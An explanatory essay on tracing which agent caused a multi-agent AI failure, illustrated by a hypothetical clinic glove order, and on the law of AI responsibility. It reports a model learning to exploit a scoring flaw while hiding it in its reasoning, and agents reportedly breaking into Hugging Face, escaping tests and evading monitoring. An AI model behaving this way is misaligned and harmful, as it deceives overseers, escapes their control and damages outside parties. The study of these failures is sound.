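Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error by a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. They take a failed run, replace one mistaken action with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged and adjust what follows. If the task would then have succeeded, the mistake was decisive. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected. Then

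Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0, and Δ(i, t) = 0 otherwise.

Two steps in the glove order pass this test. The comparison agent relayed a stranger's claim without checking it, and the purchasing agent then placed the order without opening the merchant's product listing. If either agent had checked, the clinic would have kept its €4,800.

When several errors are decisive, Zhang and colleagues pick the earliest, here the comparison agent's. That rule is reasonable for scoring a benchmark, which needs a single correct answer, but it is a poor way to decide who should answer for a loss, because it excuses a later party that skipped an easy check. The result also depends on where the log begins. A vendor that holds only its own log would trace the earliest mistake to its own agent, even if another agent had erred earlier.

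Researchers disagree about what should happen after the correction. Zhang and colleagues correct the later actions too, while Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, rerun the system from the corrected step without fixing any later mistakes. Even with a truthful answer, the purchasing agent might have gone on to buy sterile gloves in the wrong size. Under Zhang and colleagues' looser definition, the untruthful answer would still count as the cause of the failure, because the order could have been saved at that point. Under the stricter definition in *ReCast*, it would count only if the agent would then have placed the right order.

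The stricter definition can miss a cause. Suppose the purchasing agent had asked two comparison services, both had passed on the false sentence, and either answer could have triggered the order on its own. If an investigator corrected one answer and ran the system again, the other would still trigger the order, so neither service's error would count as decisive. The investigator would have to correct both answers together to see that they contributed. Both errors would count under the looser definition, because the investigator would also correct the purchasing agent's later actions.

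*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several defensible explanations, so a benchmark with one answer per failure treats other reasonable answers as wrong. The glove order seems to be such a case. A useful finding would list both decisive steps and let a forum decide how much each one matters.

### How often software finds the step

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When to test whether a language model can do this work from a log. It contains 184 failures by systems in which several agents work together to answer a question. In 126 of them, software generated the system for that particular question, and the logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system whose logs have up to 130 steps.

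Three experts read the logs and labelled the agent at fault, the decisive step and the reason. This took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels, which the group settled by discussion. The labels treated as correct are therefore the experts' agreed interpretations of the logs.

GPT-4o then tried to match the experts' answers using three methods: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step and stopping at the first mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best at naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, but it found the right step only 8.7% of the time on average, below the 11.6% expected from picking steps at random. The best result for finding the step was 14.2%, from a different method.

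Later methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest step accuracy in the table below. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy nearly as high with DuoTrace, a filter that picks out suspicious steps and passes them, with their context, to an existing method, CORRECT.

| Method | Model | Right agent | Right step |
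|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once, 2025 | GPT-4o | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step, 2025 | GPT-4o | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Whole log at once, repeated in 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace, 2026 | Qwen3.5-plus | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| DeFA, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The comparison is approximate because the 2025 rows weight the two kinds of system equally, while the 2026 rows pool all the failures. The third row suggests that a newer model accounts for only a small part of the gain in step accuracy.

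DeFA first maps which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and where they spread, and uses a model to choose among those steps. In one example, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, another agent compared it with a second ranking at step 16, and step 19 gave the number of shared films as five instead of six. The retrieved table included the missing film, so DeFA attributed the error to step 16, where the second agent had overlooked it. If the table had been wrong, step 12 would have been the obvious place to look first.

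Long logs are still difficult. Jin and colleagues find the exact step in only 33.3% of the Magentic-One failures, up from 8.8% for the best method in 2025.

Even DeFA identifies the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases, which is far too often for deciding who bears a loss. It could still give an investigator somewhere to start, since the step it picks is within three steps of the labelled one 71.7% of the time. Weaker tools can be useful to vendors too. In the 2025 tests, all three methods were unreliable on individual cases but correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in Magentic-One. That would help a vendor choose which component to repair, but it wouldn't help a clinic find out what caused one bad order.

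### Why planted errors are easier to find

Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark, avoids disputed labels by using failures caused on purpose. Its makers add an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step to cause a mistake there, then let the run continue. Scores on this benchmark are much higher. Deng and colleagues find the exact step in 80.3% of 300 text runs, and Jin and colleagues reach 91.4% after training on part of the benchmark.

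Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, give good reasons to distrust some of these scores. They built a simple classifier that looks at the words of one step at a time, so it cannot check a step against the rest of the run. It still found the planted error in every run by ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, and in 95.2% of runs by another system, smolagents. In 310 of 311 ALFAgent runs, the planted error was also the last step with any written reasoning, so it could be found by picking that step without reading the reasoning.

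Models trained on the ALFAgent labels learned this pattern and scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning, these models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of models not trained on the labels fell by at most nine. DeFA uses general models without this training, so its 80.3% score is probably less affected by the pattern than ReCast's 91.4%. Xu and Gao didn't test ReCast.

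Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes planted errors with mistakes that agents made on their own. A word-based classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. Nobody planted mistakes inside the agents that handled the clinic's order, so the lower figures from Who&When are a better guide to how well these tools would work in that case.

### Running the order again

All these methods use a log to infer what would have happened. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that researchers define causes by a counterfactual but often don't run it. It proposes that anyone who blames part of an agent's history for a failure should restore the agent to an earlier state, change only that part, and let the agent continue.

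This is called replay. For the glove order, an investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Restore the purchasing agent, its tools and its data to their state just before it read the comparison agent's answer.
2. Remove the false claim from the answer and leave the rest unchanged.
3. Let the agent continue with a simulated payment system, and note whether it orders the gloves.
4. Restore the same state again, leave the answer as it was, and let the agent continue.
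5. Repeat both versions many times.

The unchanged reruns are necessary because language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same agent can act differently on the same input. Suppose the agent orders the wrong gloves in 60 of 100 unchanged reruns. If an investigator removes the claim, runs the agent once and sees no order, this proves very little, because the agent also didn't order them in 40 of the unchanged reruns. If the agent orders the gloves in only five of 100 reruns without the claim, the claim clearly mattered.

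A bigger problem is that the agent's surroundings may have changed. The developer may have retired the model version, the merchant may have changed its prices, and the comparison service may now give a different answer. Investigators can feed the agent recorded answers from the original run, but only for requests it made then. The purchasing agent never opened the merchant's listing, so if it does in an altered rerun, investigators will have no recorded page to show it, and someone will have to reconstruct what the page displayed that day.

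*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore considers separately which reconstructed runs are close enough to the original to analyse. The unchanged reruns give some indication. If the agent never orders the wrong gloves in 100 of them, either the original order was a rare accident or the reconstruction has left something out, and the investigator couldn't determine which by doing more reruns.

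A successful replay can also point to the wrong step. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by whether acting on it changes the outcome, but acknowledges that the most effective intervention may not be the earliest cause. Blocking the payment would have prevented the clinic's loss in every rerun, but the payment service was processing a valid order, so it would be odd to conclude that it caused the loss.

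### From causes to shares of responsibility

Hu and colleagues propose a way to turn counterfactuals into shares. They define the causal contribution of a party p to a harm ω in a run τ as

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

where τ₋ₚ is the same run with p's relevant decisions removed or neutralised. The contribution is the amount by which p's decisions raised the probability of the harm. They call it a theoretical anchor that nobody can observe directly, though replay can approximate it.

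In the invented replay, the false claim raised the chance of a bad order from 5% to 60%, so the comparison operator's contribution is 55 percentage points. Suppose that in a second set of reruns, the purchasing agent must open the merchant's listing, and bad orders occur 10% of the time. The vendor's contribution is then 50 points. The two contributions add up to 105 points, although the chance of harm was only 60%. The total is higher because either party alone could have prevented most of the harm, so the same harm is counted against both.

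Hu and colleagues turn contributions into shares under three conditions:

- A party's share is proportional to its causal contribution, provided that a reasonably informed actor in its role should have foreseen the harm. Otherwise the share is zero.
- All the shares add up to one, including a residual share for institutions such as regulators and certifiers that could have closed the gap.
- A party that contributed to a foreseeable harm always has a share above zero.

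The foreseeability test is sensible because it prevents a vendor from escaping responsibility by failing to investigate its product's risks. The conditions fix the ratio between the operator's and the vendor's shares at 55 to 50, but not how much of the total goes to institutions. If institutions bear none of it, the operator's share is about 52%, or about €2,500 of the clinic's loss. If they bear half, the operator's share is about 26%, or about €1,250. No log or replay could determine which share is correct.

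Hu and colleagues call the full version of their scheme a responsibility tensor. It gives each party a score between zero and one for each harm on each of several dimensions, such as law, professional practice and technical standards. A weighted average of these scores gives the party's overall share of responsibility. People have to choose the weights, and Hu and colleagues want them to do so openly before deployment so that others can contest the choice. This openness is an advantage over an unexplained verdict, but the result still depends on value judgements, which its numerical precision may make easy to forget.

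Their preliminary experiments test a narrower question, whether monitoring software can predict failure from the early steps of agents' runs on four benchmarks. The trained monitors did substantially better than chance and better than a language model with no training for the task. One version sorted the steps into human-readable states. For web-browsing agents, runs in a state marked by a badly aimed search query had an estimated failure risk of 51%, and runs tended to enter that state about a quarter of the way through. Runs in a state marked by productive backtracking had an estimated risk of 8.5%.

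Such warnings could help someone stop a run in time, but predicting a failure is different from finding its cause. Another warning state, with a risk of 55%, involved error messages such as "out of stock". That message is a good sign that a purchase will fail, but it would be absurd to blame whatever displayed it. The experiments did not estimate κ as the paper defines it, because nobody removed a party's decisions and measured the change. Hu and colleagues are interpreting an example when they assign one warning state to the developer of an add-on skill and another to the platform.

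### When nobody has the log

All of this requires a record of the run. Sometimes only the agents' text is left, perhaps because someone pasted it into an email without the agents' names. Nian and colleagues report tests of implicit execution tracing, a method for working out which agent wrote which part.

This method works like a watermark with a different key for each agent. As an agent generates text, the software slightly shifts the odds of certain words in a pattern set by the agent's key. An auditor with the list of keys later moves a window along the text, checks which key fits best at each point, and marks a boundary where the best fit changes.

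In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens, the short pieces of text that models generate, to the right agent. It also recovered the order of the agents' contributions with a similarity score of at least 0.91. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, it identified the right agent only 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, compared with at most 4.2% for the other methods tested.

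The second result looks weak. With four to six candidates, random guessing would name the right agent 17% to 25% of the time. The other methods' very low scores suggest that the test was stricter than a simple choice among candidates, so this method may well have found real information. But a method that is wrong three times in four couldn't support a claim against anyone.

The method also works only if the software embedded the signals when the agents wrote the text, and a company that expected trouble might not have used them. The signals would have added little evidence about the glove order, because an agent that copies a sentence word for word has almost no choice of words in which to hide one.

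### Whether written reasoning is an account

Suppose the vendor finds a note that the purchasing agent generated just before the order: "The supplier's gloves are confirmed sterile and are the cheapest option that meets the requirement." Whether the clinic should accept this apparent explanation depends on what the text is evidence of and who takes responsibility for its accuracy.

There are good reasons to treat such notes as evidence. The agent produced the note before it acted, when there was no complaint to answer. The note then became part of the model's input at the next step, so it may have influenced the order. Investigators can also use it to decide what to look for, in this case whatever "confirmed" the claim.

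Xu and Gao measured how much reading an agent's reasoning helps in locating an error. Three general models located the planted mistake in 56% to 59% of ALFAgent runs when they could read the reasoning. Without it, their accuracy fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. In one run, the agent wrote in its reasoning that a book was ready to be placed, though an earlier step showed that the book wasn't there, so a reader can find the mistake by comparing the two steps.

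The same experiment shows why finding a mistake is different from explaining it. The agent made the planted errors because researchers had inserted an instruction into its prompt. Someone who read only its reasoning about the book would find the right step but might wrongly conclude that the agent had lost track of the book.

The opposing view is that stated reasons are only more output. A model generates its explanation the same way it generates its order, and the explanation may not describe the process that produced the order. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39%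 of the time.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where it could earn a higher score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to do so on more than 99% of questions, but in most settings it mentioned the exploit in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. Developers generally say that written reasoning is worth checking for signs of trouble but is too incomplete to rule trouble out.

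These results would worry anyone investigating the glove order, because the false sentence on the web page worked much like a hint. But they don't show that written reasoning is worthless. Both models are now old, and while a model can answer an exam question without writing down what influenced it, an agent working through a long task may have to write down intermediate results to use them later. If the agent's note cites the comparison service, an investigator has a specific claim to check, but the service may still have been the cause even if the note doesn't mention it.

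Explanations requested afterwards are weaker. If the clinic asks the agent next week why it chose those gloves, the vendor's software will send the log, or part of it, to a model and ask for an answer. That model has no separate memory of the computation that led to the order, and it may be a newer version than the one that placed it. Its task is much like that of the judges in Who&When. In Deng and colleagues' tests, a general model that read whole logs at once found the right step in 18% of cases.

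Even an accurate note would not be an account in Bovens's sense, because the agent faces no consequences. If an engineer at the vendor examines the note, concludes that the agent relied on the comparison service, and tells the clinic this on the vendor's behalf, the vendor has given an account. The clinic can then ask why the product relied on that service, and the vendor can't reply that the explanation was only a model's output. Whether a court would admit the note as evidence is a separate question.

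The clinic may also find no record of the agent's reasoning. Only two of the eight text-based systems in Who&When Pro keep one.

### What would corroborate a stated reason

Some of the note's claims can be checked against other records. The vendor's log should contain an answer from the comparison agent that includes the word "sterile" and was received before the order, and the operator's copy should match. If neither company has a record of the word, the note is wrong about what the agent had been told, and its explanation of the order fails too.

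A match shows that the agent had the information, but not that the information changed its behaviour. The agent might have bought the cheapest gloves whatever it had read. Replay can separate these possibilities because an investigator can remove the information cited in the note and run the agent again. The table gives two invented sets of results, with 100 reruns per row.

| What the agent reads before deciding | Bad orders if the stated reason is right | Bad orders if it is wrong |
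|---|---|---|
| The original answer | 60 | 60 |
| The same answer without the claim that the gloves are sterile | 5 | 58 |
| The original answer with the price raised to match other suppliers | 55 | 8 |

In the middle column, the order depended mostly on the claim and little on price. In the last column, it depended mostly on price, and the respectable reason given in the note had almost no effect. In the first case, the vendor should make its agent check product claims against a second source. In the second, the vendor should find out why its agent puts price ahead of an explicit requirement.

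Replay shows only how the agent tends to behave in that situation, so it is strong but indirect evidence about the order that cost the clinic €4,800. If removing the claim reduced bad orders only from 60 to 40, the investigator could say that the claim made such orders more likely, but not whether this particular order would have happened without it.

The vendor is usually the only party able to restore the agent to its earlier state, and it has an interest in the result. A clinic that accepts the vendor's offer to run the test should agree in advance on the change to make and the number of reruns, and ask for the results of every rerun. Otherwise the vendor could keep trying different changes until one put the blame on the comparison service.

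## Who must answer, and who must pay

Suppose replays of the glove order show that the false claim about sterility caused the purchase, and that opening the merchant's own listing would have prevented it. The clinic still doesn't know who owes it €4,800. A court can find that a company's software caused a loss and still decide that the company owes nothing, for instance because it took reasonable care. Some philosophers argue that when a machine has learned its own behaviour, there may be nobody who deserves the blame.

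### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in a 2004 article, *The Responsibility Gap*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns acts on rules it has acquired from data and experience. Nobody wrote those rules, and often nobody can read them.
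3. Its makers and users therefore cannot predict or control some of what it does.
4. The machine is not a fit subject of blame either.
5. So for some harms nobody is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

The argument depends heavily on what people must be able to predict. Any engineer at the glove vendor could have foreseen that an agent that reads the open web will sometimes treat a false statement as true, even if none could have foreseen that it would do so with this sentence about these gloves. Similarly, dog owners can't predict when a bad-tempered dog will bite, but they can keep it on a lead. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough to make someone responsible, a responsibility gap remains only for harms that no competent person would have expected, which are much rarer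 than Matthias's argument suggests.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denied that the gap exists. He thought that pessimists who want to stop using the machines and optimists who want to bridge the gap were both wrong to accept that there is one. He argued that ordinary practices of responsibility are flexible enough for people to demand explanations, insist on repairs and expect somebody to take charge, even when no individual controlled the outcome. His argument is convincing about what people can do after a harm, but less convincing about whether anyone deserves punishment, which is what worried Matthias.

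Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), thought the debate had run several problems together.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could appear in the glove case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who fairly deserves blame | Several companies each made a small, common mistake |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own conduct to others | The manager can't tell a colleague why "her" purchase went wrong |
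| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to citizens | A public clinic can't give a patient the reason for a cancelled operation |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing the harm is their job and are able to do it | The vendor leaves supplier checks to the clinic, and the clinic leaves them to the vendor |

Matthias's argument is mostly about the culpability gap. Liability law can work around that gap by making someone pay without blaming them, but payment does not close the other three gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to keep systems responsive to human reasons, and to make sure that at least one person understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

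M. C. Elish warned of the opposite error, blaming somebody who had little control. Medsker and Virmani applied her term for this, "moral crumple zone", to the Amazon engineer. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines accidents such as the loss of Air France flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with a confusing situation. Public discussion then concentrated on the pilots' errors. In the clinic, the obvious person to blame is the manager who connected the agent to the bank account. So a rule that somebody must always answer also needs a good way of choosing that person.

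### A tool and its user

In law, an "agent" is a person or company that acts for another, so software does not qualify. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. The law firm Dickinson Wright points out that this makes it harder for companies to blame their software. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who was on a "frolic", meaning an errand of their own, but that argument does not fit a tool, which has no purposes of its own.

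Read strictly, the rule could treat the clinic more harshly than the rule for human staff. If a clerk with a €5,000 limit ordered €50,000 worth of gloves, the merchant would have to show that the clinic had made the clerk appear to have that much authority. An instrument is not a person who can lack authority, so the clinic might be left arguing that the merchant should have noticed an obvious mistake.

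The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, applies a similar idea to contracts. It calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent", and it lets two such programs form a binding contract even if no person looks at the terms. The drafters' comments describe an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters also anticipated programs that would learn from experience, and left courts room to adapt the definition.

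The merchant shipped what its listing described, so the clinic would normally have to pay. That would change if the merchant had written the false text, because a buyer can usually cancel a sale that the seller obtained by misrepresentation. The outcome therefore depends more on who wrote the false text than on how autonomous the purchasing agent was.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known case about a company's responsibility for what its software tells people. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, but the airline's policy required him to ask before the flight. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity". The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and ordered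 Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. The tribunal hears small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but few judges seem likely to accept the airline's argument.

The clinic could try a claim like Moffatt's against the operator of the comparison agent, which passed on the false statement. But Moffatt was the airline's customer, whereas the clinic has no contract with the operator. The clinic would have to persuade a court that the operator owed a duty of care to anyone whose software queried its agent, and that it was reasonable for software to rely on the answer.

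A company that supplies software can itself be its customer's legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, whose software screens candidates, was liable for discrimination as the employers' agent. The court was interpreting employment law at an early stage of the case, so the clinic couldn't use the ruling to recover any money. But the ruling does suggest that a vendor that takes over part of a customer's work cannot always claim to be only a toolmaker.

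Negligence requires a claimant to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and that breaching it caused the harm. Product liability covers harm from defective products and often requires no proof of carelessness, but the claimant must persuade the court that the software is a product. Dickinson Wright notes that a federal court in Florida let such claims against a chatbot company proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Both routes work better for injured people than for businesses that have lost money, because American courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in tort.

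The table gives the likely results if American law applied. The last column is for the case where nobody noticed the problem and a patient caught an infection.

| Rule | The clinic's €4,800 | The infected patient |
|---|---|---|
| Software as an instrument; electronic agents | The order binds the clinic | The clinic can't treat its agent as a separate wrongdoer |
| Misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt* | Possible claim against the merchant if it wrote the text, or against the operator if it owed a duty of care | Little help, since the patient never relied on the claim |
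| Vendor as legal agent, as in *Mobley* | Little help outside the laws the court was interpreting | Little help |
| Negligence | Usually unavailable for purely financial loss | Available against the clinic, and perhaps the vendor and operator |
| Product liability | Usually unavailable for purely financial loss | Possible against the vendor if the court treats the agent as a product |

So a patient would have several possible defendants, while the clinic would probably bear its own loss unless its contract with the vendor provides otherwise. In this case, the law avoids a gap by leaving the loss with the party closest to the agent. That is sensible if the clinic chose careless settings, but if it had no practical way to check the assumptions the agent was acting on, it bears the loss for a failure it had little control over, as individual operators do in Elish's crumple zone.

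### California's ban on blaming the AI

In October 2025, California's governor signed AB 316, a bill by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell that became section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. The section bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Krell's announcement, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), presents the bill as a simple guardrail that will last as the technology changes.

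The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won with that argument, so the law mainly stops future defendants from using it. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the aim but feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Legislature (2025) amended the bill in September to clarify the point. The final text, published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets defendants present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of another person or entity.

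A claimant still has to prove every element of the case. If an infected patient sued the glove vendor for negligence, the vendor could not defend itself by saying the agent chose the gloves on its own. But the patient would have to show what care a reasonable vendor would have taken, that this vendor took less, and that the difference caused the infection. The statute doesn't require anyone to keep or hand over the logs that would prove this.

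It also allows much of Matthias's argument. A vendor can't claim that nobody is responsible because the model acted by itself, but it can claim that no reasonable company would have foreseen the harm. That claim will be hard to defend when the failure is well known, such as an agent relying on a false web page, but it might succeed when the failure is of a new kind.

The ban may matter most when a jury divides the blame. In California, each defendant pays for pain and suffering only in proportion to its own fault. If a jury awarded the patient $100,000 for pain and assigned half the fault to the agent, no one would have to pay half the award. Defendants can still blame "any other person or entity", but section 1714.46 should prevent them from blaming the software itself.

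### LASST v. OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and code. On 29 September, a New York non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the break-in in San Francisco Superior Court. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

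LASST was not a victim of the attack. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Politico that he acted after Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue and Nvidia agreed to buy the company. According to California Political Review, he thought it important that "somebody do it". His decision shows a weakness in relying on victims to enforce the law. A victim may have commercial reasons not to sue, even if the public would benefit from hearing the evidence in court.

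California's anti-hacking statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, lets the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data sue. LASST therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge business practices that break some other law. A private plaintiff can sue under that law only if it lost money or property as a result of the practice. LASST argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the breach.

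The argument has some support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet the requirement by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission. Resources spent preparing the lawsuit don't count. LASST will therefore need to show what it did about the breach besides suing, which could be difficult for a group of lawyers.

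Knowledge is the harder issue. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's claim that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission, and that employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or "willful blindness". The claim about the agents fits badly with the view that software is only an instrument, because an instrument cannot know anything. The claim about employees is more conventional. LASST points to OpenAI's decision to switch off cyber safeguards and give agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. Those facts could well show carelessness, but the court will have to decide whether they also show knowledge. AB 316, which LASST cites, cannot establish that knowledge.

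LASST also argues that it is unfair for OpenAI to leave other organisations to pay for defending themselves against its experiments. It seeks an injunction (a court order to stop the conduct), not damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation or causing others to do so. If the order repeated the statute's requirement of knowledge, OpenAI could dispute any future breach by denying that it acted knowingly. Whitmer hopes that an order would still push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

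OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" and said it had taken a series of actions in response to the breach. The company also points to its published technical report, its slower pace of development and a model it held back, according to Dickinson Wright. No ruling had been reported by mid-November.

### Suits by Florida and California

State attorneys general don't face the same obstacle over standing. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. His *Complaint* (2026) is about ChatGPT, which it links to suicides, mass shootings and compulsive use by children. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims, including negligence, strict liability, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance. Florida wants damages and up to $10,000 for each violation.

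Florida also wants OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to pay personally. It alleges that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production and approved the conduct that caused harm. Shareholders often bear a company's penalties, whereas personal liability would make someone with power over the product pay. But Florida will have to prove what Altman himself did, because running a company doesn't by itself make someone liable for everything it does.

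In late September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from developing new models unless a third party approved their safety guardrails. By then, the state was also alleging that agents had escaped test environments and evaded monitoring. The case began with a chatbot, but it may therefore also test how far a state court will supervise the development of agents.

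California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, which is conduct that interferes with a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger unsafe testing poses to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value.

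Bonta called the attack predictable, which anticipates any defence that OpenAI could not have foreseen it. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade, and its own reports of losing control of agents on more than 80 occasions during testing. Those reports are not 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders, but each earlier loss of control would make it harder for OpenAI to claim surprise at a later one.

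The fixed penalties might be small. California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found 80 violations and penalized both named OpenAI entities for each one, the total would be $400,000. It could also count violations differently, for example by treating each misled user as a separate violation. The demand that OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct could be much larger.

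OpenAI's spokesperson said California had singled the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court had ruled on California's claims when the International Business Times reported on them on 17 November.

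### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation. The bill that Senators Hawley and Murphy announced in October would make that law easier to apply to companies whose agents hack others. MeriTalk describes different tests for the two groups it covers:

| Who | When they would be liable |
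|---|---|
| Operators, who run an agent | They knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss |
| Developers | They knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place |

Developers would face civil and criminal liability. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences.

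The description does not make clear whether the operator or the agent has to be reckless. Hawley himself says in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* that users should be liable when they deploy agents recklessly. That makes more sense, because a court can examine what an operator knew and which warnings it ignored.

The knowledge test may rule out few cases against leading developers, since any of them has reason to know that a model good at programming can also find flaws in other people's software. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable, which resembles negligence. That seems a fair basis for compensation but a severe one for prison, since a jury could convict engineers or executives for misjudging a standard that experts still dispute.

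Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports testimony from Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, that lawmakers wrote intent requirements for human offenders and that these could limit the use of hacking laws. He thinks existing consumer protection and tort law can deal with many cases, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. A claimant would then not have to show what anyone at the company knew, but would still have to connect the harm to the company's agent.

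Some of Hawley's Republican colleagues worried about competition with China. Joni Ernst said the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected more regulation. The White House instead obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, which Trump called "morally binding". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports Senator Richard Blumenthal's objection that companies could stop feeling bound. The concern about China is a reason to keep compliance costs low, but it doesn't explain why the victims of a hack should pay for damage that results from the developer's speed.

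The bill had not become law when Dickinson Wright discussed it on 9 November. It would not help the clinic anyway, because the sale of the wrong gloves involved no hacking.

Another, broader bill from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), or AI LEAD Act, would create liability for developers and deployers of AI products that harm businesses or consumers. Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* explains that the bill would classify AI systems as products. For federal purposes, that would settle a question *Garcia* left open.

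### What contracts move to the customer

While legislators debate how to make AI companies liable, the companies' contracts often assign losses to customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

Software contracts commonly include three other kinds of clause. An exclusion removes liability for some kinds of loss, such as lost profits. A cap limits what the vendor pays, often to the fees for the past year. An indemnity obliges one party to reimburse the other when an outsider sues. If the clinic pays €100 a month for its purchasing agent and the contract has a one-year cap, it can recover at most €1,200, a quarter of its loss. If it also gave the vendor a broad indemnity, it might have to reimburse the vendor when a patient sues.

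There is a reasonable case for moving some of the risk to the clinic. It knows that it buys for surgeons, while a model developer may not know what its model is buying or for whom. The clinic can also set a lower purchase limit or require a nurse to approve certain products. But only the developer can fix some faults, such as the model's tendency to accept false claims, and a contract that leaves every loss with the customer gives the developer less reason to fix them.

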